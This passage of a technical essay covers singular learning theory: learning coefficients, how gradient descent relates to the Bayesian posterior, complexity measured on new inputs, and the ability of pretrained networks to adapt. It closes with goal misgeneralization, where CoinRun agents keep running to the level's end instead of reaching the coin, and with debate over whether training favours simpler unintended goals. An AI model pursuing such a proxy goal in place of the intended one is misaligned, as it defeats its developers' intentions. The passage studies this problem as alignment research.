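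In a one-weight classifier, an exponent estimated at ordinary tolerances can be far from the exact one. Suppose the label is always "yes", the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), and w ranges from 0 to 20. The loss is below 0.0001 on about 54 per cent of this interval and below 0.00001 on about 42 per cent. Between these two tolerances, the volume shrinks roughly as the tolerance to the power 0.1. However, the lowest loss is at w = 20, where the slope is not zero, so the exact exponent for the excess over this minimum is 1.

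The two rules may also differ in loss in practice. Each wrong label adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the loss, so a network that mislabels 1 per cent of 200,000 training strings has a total loss of at least about 1,400. A difference of 10 between coefficients contributes only about 122 to the log odds. Complexity alone separates the two rules only if their losses match much more closely than 99 per cent accuracy guarantees.

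Wang and Murfet's experiment with a small language model included a change closer to narrowing the support. They identified tokens that continue a sequence seen earlier in the same text, and multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Weights of 2 and 4 made the attention heads that copy these sequences form sooner. A weight of 0, which removes the strongest examples of this copying from the loss, almost entirely prevented the heads from forming.

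### A general solution and a memorizing one

When two solutions differ clearly in loss, the theory predicts that the simpler one can dominate at first and the more accurate one later. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for this order in transformers that learn to do regression from examples in their input (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*).

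Each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a vector with eight normally distributed entries, and y = t·x plus noise with variance 0.125. The vector t, known as the task, is the same throughout a sequence. The transformer predicts each y from the current x and the earlier pairs, and is not given t. Carroll and colleagues drew a fixed set of M tasks and gave every training sequence one of them. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further run used a new task for every sequence.

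The general solution to this problem is ridge regression. It estimates the task as

(XᵀX + 0.125·I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X and Y contain the earlier inputs and outputs and I is the identity matrix. This works for new tasks as well as old ones. The memorizing solution takes a weighted average of the M training tasks, where task tₘ has weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − tₘ·x)² / 0.25),

and the sum runs over the earlier pairs. For any finite M, this solution has the lowest possible training loss, but it does badly on tasks outside the set.

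Unlike the bracket rules, these two solutions disagree on the support. The noise is normally distributed, so any sequence of numbers is possible under any task, and the support includes sequences from new tasks, though they are extremely improbable. With one training task, a sequence from a typical new task has a log density about 1,000 lower than a sequence from the training task. The experiment therefore tests the trade-off between loss and complexity rather than the choice between solutions with equal loss.

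With few tasks, the transformers went directly to the memorizing solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached the general solution and then left it. Their loss on new tasks fell and later rose, and it was lowest after about 2,600 training steps with 16 tasks and 14,700 with 128. With 362 or more tasks, they went to the general solution and stayed there until training ended at 150,000 steps.

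Carroll and colleagues explain this order with the same inequality that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use. As M grows, the memorizing solution has more tasks to store and a smaller advantage in loss, so the general solution should last longer. The measurements mostly followed this pattern. As M increased, the loss gap shrank and the estimated coefficient of the memorizing networks rose, passing that of the general solution at about the values of M where the detour began.

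Some results fit the theory less well. The estimates for memorizing networks stopped rising above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues take as a hint that these networks only partly implement the memorizing solution. Estimates made during training rose sharply near the switch for some values of M, but not clearly for larger ones. The theory also predicts that the memorizing solution should eventually replace the general one for every finite M, but networks trained on 362 or more tasks never switched. This could be due to limited capacity, too little training, weights that have become hard to change, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, and Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion.

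The detour has other proposed explanations. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that most explanations assume a competition between separate memorizing and generalizing mechanisms, while others treat the network as a changing mixture of the two solutions. The order in which the solutions appear does not by itself show that the learning coefficient causes the switch.

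### Does gradient descent favour what the posterior favours?

The experiments used gradient descent, but the theorems concern the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that after a given number of training steps, gradient descent favors the solutions that the posterior would favor after some number of examples, and that this number grows as training continues. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

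In the model with inputs A and B, gradient descent and the posterior can favour a = 1 by very different odds. With training on A only, the excess loss ½a²(a − 1)⁴ has a peak between its two minima, at a = 1/3. Gradient descent with very small steps and no noise goes to a = 0 if it starts below 1/3 and to a = 1 if it starts above. If the starting value is uniform between −1/2 and 3/2, 58 per cent of runs end at a = 1, which is odds of 1.4 to 1. These odds don't depend on the number of examples, whereas the posterior odds grow with it, reaching about 27 to 1 after a million examples.

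Noise can bring training closer to sampling from the posterior. Cullen and colleagues give conditions under which gradient descent on small random batches behaves like sampling from a tempered posterior, which has a different inverse temperature. The steps and batches must be small, and the gradient noise must change slowly as the weights change. Even then, the sampler needs enough time to move between solutions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training without noise can get stuck in a local minimum, whereas the posterior with even a little noise cannot.

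*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) considers it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior, partly because of the time required. Langevin dynamics, which adds suitable random noise to each step, would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long run. Ordinary gradient descent also produces a distribution over weights that differs from the posterior on small scales. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material. They defend the weaker claim that gradient descent settles locally into a tempered posterior that also reflects which regions it can reach.

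Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a mathematical reason why noisy training might drift towards lower coefficients. Larsson studies Langevin dynamics in the limit of a small learning rate, starting from a parameter with zero loss. The analysis indicates that noise then moves the parameter along the set of zero-loss parameters, from regions with higher coefficients into regions with lower ones.

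The earlier example K = a²b⁴ shows the mechanism. Zero-loss parameters lie on the line a = 0, with coefficient 1/2, and on the line b = 0, with coefficient 1/4. Suppose the process starts on the line a = 0, away from the point where the lines cross. Random noise keeps pushing a slightly away from zero, and the loss then pulls b towards zero. Averaged over the fast movements of a, the drift in b is −2/b, whose size grows without limit as b approaches zero. The process reaches the line b = 0 and stays there.

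Larsson derives this limiting behaviour but does not prove that the process converges to it. The analysis requires noise of equal strength in every direction and a loss that is analytic, which excludes ReLU networks. It describes movement only within a connected set of zero-loss parameters. In the A and B model, the segments a = 0 and a = 1 are separate, so a process that starts on the first cannot reach the second in this limit, even though the second has the lower coefficient.

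Wang and Murfet's bracket networks, retrained on the original data, had scores that formed two groups with an overall mean of 0.310, which suggests odds of roughly 2 to 1 for the equal-count rule. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 between the two rules' learning coefficients would give posterior odds of about 200,000 to 1. If training sampled from the posterior, the coefficients would therefore have to lie within about 0.07 of each other, unless differences in loss or in the constant terms compensated. A strong dependence on the starting point is a simpler explanation for the mixture.

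Wang and Murfet still count their retraining results as support for the hypothesis, because the comparison of estimated coefficients shifted in the same direction as the learned rules on both altered sets. But two altered sets are few, and adding tens of thousands of strings changes the gradient at every step as well as the coefficients. A third set that repeated the same number of randomly chosen strings would help separate the effect of the type of string from the effect of repetition.

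All of these networks are small. The bracket transformers have between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, Carroll and colleagues' main network has 2.65 million, and Wang and Murfet's language model has about 3 million. In the bracket and regression tasks, the researchers also knew the competing solutions in advance and could construct inputs that distinguished them. Li and colleagues warn that a similar analysis may be harder in realistic settings, where the possible rules are unknown and researchers cannot train hundreds of models for comparison. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since collecting the susceptibilities for the language-model experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model.

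## Measuring complexity on inputs other than the training inputs

Researchers told the two bracket rules apart by testing networks on strings that training had left out. One could likewise compute the learning coefficient under a distribution that includes such inputs. This requires choosing the new inputs and, in some versions, deciding which outputs count as correct on them. The result describes an already trained network and does not influence the posterior, which still depends on the coefficient under the training distribution.

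### The trained parameter on different data

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, keep the trained parameter w* and change the data distribution to q′, under which the average loss is L′. They take a small region around w* in which no parameter has a lower L′ than w*, and measure how fast the volume of parameters with L′(w) − L′(w*) below a tolerance shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero. The exponent of this scaling is the data-refined learning coefficient. They estimate it with the sampling method described earlier, using losses from q′. They can also vary only one attention head's weights and hold the rest fixed, to measure how precisely that head's weights must be set to do well on q′. This method replaces the data altogether, whereas the susceptibilities in the bracket experiments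 measure the response to a slight change in the data.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer transformer trained on general text. Two of its heads were induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Others were multigram heads, which memorize common groups of tokens. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that induction heads would have higher estimates on computer code than on the training text, because code often repeats names and syntax, and that multigram heads whose groups are rare in code would have lower estimates. The two induction heads had nearly equal estimates on the training text, but on code one estimate was significantly higher than the other. Disabling the head with the higher estimate most harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which suggests that it had partly specialized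 in code.

These are differences between estimates, and exact coefficients could not all behave this way. Wang and colleagues describe code as part of the training distribution. Widening the inputs never lowers the exact coefficient at a true parameter, so if w* were one, no head could have a higher exact coefficient on code than on the full mixture. The estimates for the induction heads can be higher on code because they depend on a finite tolerance. Suppose code makes up 10 per cent of the text, and changing the weights in some direction affects the loss only on code. If the sampler's pull towards w* is as strong as the curvature term nβh on code, that direction contributes 0.25 to the estimate on code but only about 0.05 on the mixture. The comparison shows which weights matter most for code, but not that the exact complexity is greater there.

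The method has a more basic problem when the network is wrong on the new inputs, because w* may not be a minimum of L′. For example, the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with truth x₁ can end training at (0, 1) if x₁ = x₂ on every training input. When x₁ and x₂ vary independently in the new inputs, the loss falls steadily from (0, 1) towards (1, 0), so every region around (0, 1) contains better parameters and the coefficient is undefined. The estimator still returns a number, about −144 with 1,000 examples and the settings used for the earlier table of estimates.

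Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm that a trained network is at a minimum, and that a network in the middle of training probably isn't at one. They are more confident in the ordering of their estimates than in the exact values.

The new distribution also determines the correct outputs. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used text generated by a one-layer transformer, so the correct outputs were those of a simpler network. Early in training, the complexity estimates on this text were similar to those on the ordinary text, but they later diverged. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the heads losing information about simple token patterns relative to everything else they had learned.

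The researcher has to choose q′ before measuring complexity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method that instead searches for groups of inputs on which parts of a network can be removed without effect. The method groups inputs automatically, but it still searches only the inputs that the researcher supplies.

### Loss against the network's own outputs

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem of the missing minimum by comparing each parameter with the trained network instead of with the truth. Their behavioural loss is

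L_B(w) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(x, w) − f(x, w*)‖²,

where the sum runs over n inputs. It is zero at w* whatever the inputs are, so w* is always a minimum, and it needs no labels.

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to measure how many parameters a network really uses, to help understand its internal workings. The ordinary loss can give the wrong count because different functions may have the same average loss. Suppose a model with one weight w outputs cos w on input A and sin w on input B, while the true output is 0 on both. The average squared error is the same for every w, so the ordinary coefficient is 0 even though changing w changes the function. The behavioural loss around w* is close to ½(w − w*)², which gives a coefficient of 1/2.

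The behavioural loss is defined on the training inputs, where it gives the same coefficient as the ordinary excess loss at any true parameter, but the formula works equally well for other inputs. In the earlier model where f(A) = a(a − 1)² and f(B) = a(1 + b), using both inputs gives a coefficient of 1/2 on the segment a = 0 and 3/4 at a = 1, b = 0. These match the values found earlier by treating each function as the truth, and they reverse the order that training on A alone produces. For the ReLU unit v·ReLU(ax + b) at v = 1, a = 1 and b = −2, the behavioural coefficient is 0 on inputs from −1 to 1, where the unit is never active. On inputs from −3 to 3 it is 1, because the slope and the point where the unit switches on can vary independently.

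The trained network serves as the true function, so the true function is always realizable. The earlier volume comparisons for reweighting inputs and for adding inputs therefore both apply without further assumptions about the data.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that the matrix of second derivatives of the behavioural loss at w* is a sum over inputs, in which each input contributes products of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. For a network with one output, each input therefore raises the rank of the matrix by at most one. Half the rank is a lower bound on the local coefficient. In the linear model, the coefficient equals this bound. The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) have parallel gradients, so adding the second left the coefficient at 1/2. In the A and B model at a = 1 and b = 0, when both inputs count, the bound is only 1/2, below the coefficient of 3/4.

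The choice of inputs matters little for networks that are analytic in continuous inputs, since any interval gives the same exact coefficient. For a language model, one could include every string up to some length, but most strings are gibberish, so the coefficient would also measure how the network responds to gibberish. Including every input can even make the coefficient useless for comparing functions. In the model with a separate weight for each of 50,000 tokens, the behavioural coefficient over all tokens is 25,000 for every function the model can compute.

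For real networks, Bushnaq and colleagues also recommend computing the exponent at a fixed positive tolerance, so that small imperfections in a trained network do not count as separate functions. They call twice this exponent the effective parameter count. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem, but they suggest basing it on the question being studied, for example by using the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

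*From SLT to AIT*, which replaces average disagreement with the largest disagreement on any allowed input, shows what one gains by including more inputs and what it costs. For any parameter w* and tolerance ε, Bushnaq proves that a Bayesian learner's total loss over n examples is at most

(total loss of w*) + nε + C(w*, ε).

Here C is the logarithm of a ratio, the whole prior volume divided by the volume of parameters whose log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w* on every allowed input. The proof keeps only the contribution of these parameters to the learner's average, and it assumes nothing about how the inputs are chosen. Excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can increase the volume of these parameters and tighten the bound.

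The bound covers a learner that receives the correct label after every prediction. It limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. In the A and B model with a true output of 0 on both inputs, a million examples of A leave odds of 27 to 1 in favour of a ≈ 1, which gives the wrong output on B. About 1/28 of the posterior is still near a = 0, so by the same argument the learner's total excess loss on later examples of B is at most about log 28, or 3.3. Most of that loss may come from the first few examples. Without labels for B, the learner never corrects the error.

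### Free energy on a downstream task

Developers often train a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller, specialized one. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, ask which pretrained network will adapt best. Their measure, the downstream free energy, is

−log ∫ exp(−n′·K_down(w)) φ(w) dw,

where n′ is the number of fine-tuning examples, K_down is the excess loss on the new task, and the integral covers a small ball around the pretrained parameter w*. The measure is low if many nearby parameters do well on the new task. For large n′ it is approximately n′·K_down(w′) + λ_down log n′, where w′ is the best parameter in the ball and λ_down is the local coefficient for the new task.

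Computing this requires data from the new task, which may not exist during pretraining. Munn and Wei therefore bound it by quantities from pretraining. Their Proposition 5.1 makes two main assumptions. The probability density of each input and output pair in the new task must be at most a finite multiple M of its density in pretraining, and λ_down must not exceed the pretraining coefficient λ_pre. Then

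K_down(w′) + λ_down·(log n′)/n′ ≤ M·K_pre(w*) + D + λ_pre·(log n′)/n′.

The term D measures how much the relation between inputs and outputs has changed, and it is zero if only the input distribution changes. The proof rewrites the average over new data as a weighted average over pretraining data, in which no weight exceeds M.

If M is finite, pretraining could have produced every input in the new task. For normally distributed inputs with standard deviation 2 in pretraining and 1 in the new task, and means one unit apart, M is about 2.4. If the standard deviations are swapped, M is infinite. It is also infinite in Munn and Wei's example, where pretraining has only pictures of horses and the new task has only pictures of cars. The proposition therefore gives no information about inputs outside the support of the pretraining distribution.

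The assumption about the coefficients holds automatically if only the input distribution changes and w* is a true parameter. The pretraining distribution then gives any set of inputs at least 1/M of the probability that the new distribution gives it, so the earlier rule about widening implies λ_down ≤ λ_pre. Munn and Wei state in an example that the two coefficients are equal in this case, but the linear model with truth x₁ is a counterexample. Suppose pretraining uses the four inputs (±1, ±1) equally often, and the new task uses only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also equally often. Then M = 2, but the coefficient at w* = (1, 0) falls from 1 to 1/2. This does not affect the proposition, which requires only the inequality.

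According to the proposition, developers should choose the pretrained network with the best balance of loss and complexity. If a network β has a higher pretraining loss than a network α but a lower coefficient, the criterion prefers β as long as

n′ / log n′ < (1/M) · (λ(α) − λ(β)) / (K(β) − K(α)).

This is the inequality used earlier for limited data, with an extra factor of 1/M. The larger the change in distribution, the less a low coefficient can compensate for a higher loss.

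Munn and Wei tested the criterion on small colour photographs. They pretrained an image network on 64 classes with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings, then fine-tuned it on 20 other classes. Across 85 networks, those with lower estimated free energy in pretraining tended to have higher accuracy after fine-tuning. The correlation was −0.82 when they used all 20 classes and −0.89 for small tasks with five classes and five examples of each. Geometric complexity and neural collapse correlated more weakly with accuracy, at −0.44 and −0.19 on the small tasks. They found the same pattern with a different network on another image dataset.

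The proposition does not explain these results, because the 20 classes were absent from pretraining, which makes M infinite by the same reasoning as for horses and cars. The 85 networks also came from only 17 training configurations, each run with five random seeds. Munn and Wei chose to vary these settings because the settings were known to affect the free energy, but the settings could also improve adaptation in ways that don't involve the free energy.

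Fine-tuning also supplies correct outputs for the new task, so the experiment measures how easily a network adapts to new classes rather than how it behaves on new inputs before further training. In the A and B model, a = 1 has the lower free energy after training on A. But if the correct output on B is 0, no parameter close to a = 1 produces it, because b is at least −1/2. Fine-tuning within a small ball around a = 1 would therefore not reach the correct solution.

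### Prediction error when test inputs differ

A more direct approach is to bound the error on the new inputs. *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error When Training and Test Distributions Are Different* (Yamazaki, Kawanabe, Watanabe and colleagues, 2007) derives an upper bound on the error of Bayesian prediction in a very general setting. Its main finding is that lower-order terms, which are negligible when the training and test distributions match, become important when the distributions differ.

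The expected excess loss of the averaged prediction is nonnegative at every input, and its average over the training distribution is about λ/n. If only the input distribution changes and the test density is at most M times the training density, the average over test inputs is at most about Mλ/n. A finite M exists only if the test inputs lie within the training support.

Such a bound can be large even when the supports overlap completely. In the linear model, suppose x₁ and x₂ vary independently in 0.1 per cent of training examples and are equal in the rest, but always vary independently at test time. Then M is 1,000. With normally distributed inputs and 100,000 training examples, the expected error is about 0.00001 on the training distribution and 0.005 on the test distribution, where the bound is 0.01. The coefficient is 1 under both distributions, so it does not reflect this 500-fold difference.

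Lower-order terms in the free energy matter because a Bayesian learner's loss on the next example equals the increase in free energy from adding that example. If the example comes from the training distribution, the bounded remainders before and after adding it largely cancel, and the increase in λ log n leaves an expected error of about λ/n. An example from another distribution can change the remainder by an amount that does not shrink as n grows.

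The two priors compared earlier for the linear model with x₁ = x₂ in training show how large this effect can be. If the true function is x₁, the expected excess loss on the test input (1, −1) tends to 0.38 when both weights have a prior standard deviation of 1, and to about 0.0006 when the standard deviation for w₂ is reduced to 0.1. The training coefficient is 1/2 in both cases.

Yamazaki and colleagues also propose a version of the free energy for choosing models and their settings under a particular change of distribution. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion* (2021) presents a later method that estimates the new error from a single sampling run, for singular as well as regular models. The method allows training examples to have different weights, so a statistician can give more weight to inputs that will be common at test time. Reweighting can correct for inputs that are too rare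 in training, but not for inputs that never occur there, because there are no examples of them to reweight.

### Scoring the whole function

Other measures of complexity apply to the whole function and do not average over a distribution. One is description length, the Kolmogorov complexity mentioned earlier. It is the length of the shortest program that gives the function's output for every input, so it also depends on the function's behaviour outside the support of the training distribution.

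Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this idea to the learning coefficient. They use the Solomonoff distribution, which gives a string z a probability M(z) by adding 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with z. For data drawn from a fixed distribution, they prove that

−log M(data) ≤ n·L(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

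where m is again the multiplicity. The right-hand side is the free energy expansion. To prove the bound, they construct one program that samples a parameter from the prior to increasing precision and generates data from it. The probability of any data under this program is within a constant factor of the probability under the Bayesian model. The proof requires a model that a computer can evaluate, with probabilities that stay above a positive minimum and change at a limited rate as the parameters vary.

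The theorem gives only an upper bound on the description length of the training data. A low learning coefficient means that the data have a short description, but the function that a particular parameter computes may still need a long program because of what it does on other inputs. The theorem therefore does not show that the learning coefficient measures the complexity of the whole function.

It is also unclear whether networks prefer functions with short programs. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq thinks that a program can probably simulate any network while being only moderately longer, but that the reverse is generally false. A family of polynomials, for example, cannot simulate a general computer. Some network architectures can, but Bushnaq could not prove that this is enough to make their prior resemble one based on program length.

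Another option is to count the input features that a function uses. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a guarantee for yes-or-no rules that depend on at most k of N features. Suppose the true rule f is of this kind, and a learner finds another such rule h that fits n training examples, where

n ≥ C · (VC + k log N)/ε · log(1/(δε)).

VC is the VC dimension of the allowed rules on k features, and C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such h has error at most ε on the training distribution. The same limit holds on any other distribution where the features used by f or h have the same joint distribution as in training, however the other features change. Not knowing which features matter makes little difference, since raising N from a thousand to a million only doubles the term k log N.

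A second version of the theorem allows limited change in the relevant features. Any event involving them that has probability at least ε at test time must have had at least r times that probability in training. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/r. The ratio r plays a role similar to 1/M in the earlier bounds, but it concerns only the features in use, so the guarantee can hold even when the full training and test inputs never overlap.

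Both theorems depend on the features that h uses as well as those that f uses. In an example from Aaronson and colleagues, the true rule is x₁, and a second feature, x₂, is always 0 in training. The rule "x₁ XOR x₂", which reverses the answer when x₂ is 1, fits the training data perfectly. If x₂ is always 1 at test time, this rule is always wrong. The theorems do not cover this case, because h uses a feature whose distribution has changed. Limiting the learner to one feature would exclude the XOR rule. The learning coefficient does not impose this limit, because weights that act only on x₂ can change without affecting the output on any training input, just like weights attached to a pixel that is always black.

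Sparsity depends on which features one starts with. Aaronson and colleagues discuss a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards, so all observations of green emeralds so far also fit the claim that emeralds are grue. If the features are time and type of gem, the green rule is sparser because it uses only the type of gem, while the grue rule uses both. Goodman replied to such arguments that people who took grue as a basic concept would find green more complicated.

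The linear example has the same problem. When x₁ = x₂ in training, classifiers based on the signs of x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ agree on every training input. With features x₁ and x₂, the first two classifiers each use one feature and the third uses both. If the features are the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂, the third classifier uses one feature and the other two use both.

Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version that counts directions in input space instead of individual features, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. But these three classifiers each use a single direction, so they all get the same score. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the difference between them, because the joint distribution of x₁ and x₂ changes once the two inputs can disagree.

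An experiment with US census data illustrates how sparsity can help. Aaronson and colleagues used records of 81,451 people in California and 58,797 in Texas. They trained logistic regression models on 80 per cent of the Californians to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then tested them on the remaining Californians and on the Texans. They changed how many of the 711 data columns each model used by varying a penalty that sets some weights to zero.

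| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The accuracies are balanced, so each income group counts equally. Denser models included columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. Aaronson and colleagues present this as an association, since they compared the columns one at a time and could not check the joint condition in their theorems. As the number of columns rose from 102 to 702, accuracy in California varied by only about 0.2 percentage points, while accuracy in Texas fell by 9.5. The Californian data therefore gave almost no reason to prefer the sparser model, so that preference had to come from a prior commitment to using few columns or from labelled data in Texas.

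## What this implies for learned goals

Here, a goal is a rule that assigns actions to situations, and a system has learned a goal if its actions follow that rule. Two goals can assign the same actions in every training situation but different actions elsewhere, just as two functions can agree on the support and differ off it. Success in training therefore does not show which of the two goals a system has learned.

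Researchers have studied such cases mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to increase them. A policy is the agent's method of choosing actions based on what it observes.

### The coin experiments

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right end of the level in training, but was at a random reachable place in testing.

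On the test levels, the agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. The reward was correct throughout, so the failure was not caused by a badly written reward.

The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

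Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made agents run past the coin much less often, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar experiment that varied the range of positions instead. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins in the rest of the level, where no coins had appeared during training. The results were less encouraging in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who placed a piece of cheese within a region at the upper right corner. Agents kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

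### How many disambiguating levels are enough?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied smaller shares of disambiguating levels, where the intended goal and the unintended one, which they call the proxy, call for different behaviour. Suppose these levels make up a share p of the training levels, and returns (total discounted rewards) lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each disambiguating level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within p of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and p is at most ε, it can stop at the policy that follows the proxy.

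They propose minimizing worst-case regret instead. The regret of a policy on a level is the best possible expected return minus the policy's own. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the policy can observe which level it is in, an ideal policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of this ideal therefore has regret of at most ε under any distribution over the same levels, so it cannot follow the proxy where doing so would lower its return by more than ε on average.

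In practice, the adversaries are imperfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared several of them with ordinary training in three small grid worlds.

- In a maze with cheese usually in one corner, ordinary training needed disambiguating levels to make up about 10 per cent of the total. All the adversarial methods succeeded with 1 per cent.
- In a maze with cheese usually on a dish, ordinary training needed about 1 per cent.
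- In a maze where agents collect keys to open chests, ordinary training again needed about 10 per cent. One adversarial method did worse than ordinary training, because it estimated regret badly.

The strongest adversary knew the exact maximum return and could edit existing levels to create variants. It worked at every positive share of disambiguating levels tested, down to 0.001 per cent, although in the main experiments its edits could not turn a shared level into a disambiguating one. When the training distribution contained no disambiguating levels, adversaries succeeded only if their edits could introduce them.

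The n/log n rule from the section on rare inputs predicts that ten times as much training should reduce the required share almost tenfold. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training in the dish maze became only slightly more robust when it ran substantially longer. Either these agents do not follow the posterior closely, or the extra training was not equivalent to much more data in the Bayesian sense.

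### Ties and differences between goals

The linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is a simple version of the coin game. Let x₁ be the direction of the coin and x₂ the direction of the end of the level. The two are always equal in training, so (1, 0), which follows the coin, and (0, 1), which follows the end of the level, are both true parameters, and both have local coefficient 1/2. The theory's measure of simplicity therefore favors neither goal. The prior determines how much probability each receives, and more training of the same kind does not change those probabilities.

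If the coefficients differ, the posterior comes to favour the goal whose parameters the training data constrain less, which may or may not be the intended goal. In the earlier model with inputs A and B, let A be a level with the coin at the end and B a level with the coin elsewhere. Training on A favours a = 1 over a = 0. Whether a = 1 means "go to the coin" or "go to the end" depends on the formula for f(B), which has no effect on the training loss.

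A person's sense of what is simple is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Neither "go to yellow things" nor "go to lines" is obviously simpler, but the agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

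Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use features favoured by the network and training method, or that offer more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Their version of the keys-and-chests game rewards the agent only for opening chests, each of which requires a key. Agents trained with few keys kept collecting keys they did not need when keys were plentiful. Frequent feedback can make a proxy easier to find during training, but the coefficient measures something separate, the volume of good parameters around the proxy.

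### Does a complex goal lose to a simple one?

Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want, have often linked the complexity of human values to the risk that systems learn other goals. One version of the argument has three premises:

1. Among goals that fit the training data, training favours the simplest.
2. The intended goal is complex.
3. Some simpler goal also fits the training data.

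The conclusion that training will produce a goal other than the intended one follows only if "simple" means the same thing in all three of the argument's premises.

In singular learning theory, the first premise holds for a Bayesian learner with enough data if simplicity means a low learning coefficient under the training distribution. The usual argument for the second premise, that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, is about complexity over all situations. But exceptions that never arise in training do not affect the excess loss, so they do not by themselves raise the coefficient of the intended goal.

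Suppose the intended goal has 1,000 exceptions, the model has a separate weight for each, and training covers only ten of the exceptions. A rival goal that includes those ten and ignores the other 990 has a much shorter description. But both goals have a coefficient of 5 in training, because only ten weights affect the loss and each contributes 1/2. The other 990 weights keep their prior distribution, so if the prior favours weights near zero, the agent will probably ignore the missing exceptions. The intended goal is then less probable than the rival because of the prior and the missing data, and its probability does not fall further as training continues.

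When parameters are shared, comparing functions by their complexity over all situations can even wrongly predict which one training favours. In the A and B model, training on A alone favours the function that is more complex over both inputs, and that function could be the intended goal.

Applying the argument within the theory therefore requires showing that the intended goal has a higher coefficient than a rival goal on the training distribution itself. Listing exceptions that training omits does not show this.

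The argument can instead use description length throughout, because the length of a rule's description covers its behaviour in all situations. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analyse a learner that always chooses the shortest rule that fits its data. If the true rule takes ℓ bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error rate on the training distribution is at most

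(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 0.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. It applies equally to a shorter rule that matches the true one only in training. For such a learner, "simple" has the same meaning in all three premises, so the conclusion follows.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the risk with language models that solve nested problems step by step. A standard model reads the whole record of its work. If the answer to an inner problem happens to equal the final answer throughout training, the model can learn to copy the inner answer. A model that sees only the current subproblem cannot use this shortcut. On records modestly longer than those in training, the standard model's accuracy collapsed, while the restricted model stayed accurate. The result is consistent with a preference for short rules, but a difference in learning coefficients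 or an effect of gradient descent could also have favoured the shortcut.

The two kinds of simplicity also differ in how their advantage changes with the amount of data. If the prior halves a rule's probability for each extra bit of description, a rule that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as probable as its rival, however much data both fit. A rule whose learning coefficient is lower by 1 has an advantage that grows in proportion to n. It remains uncertain whether real networks have a prior based on description length.

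### When the training data specify the intended goal

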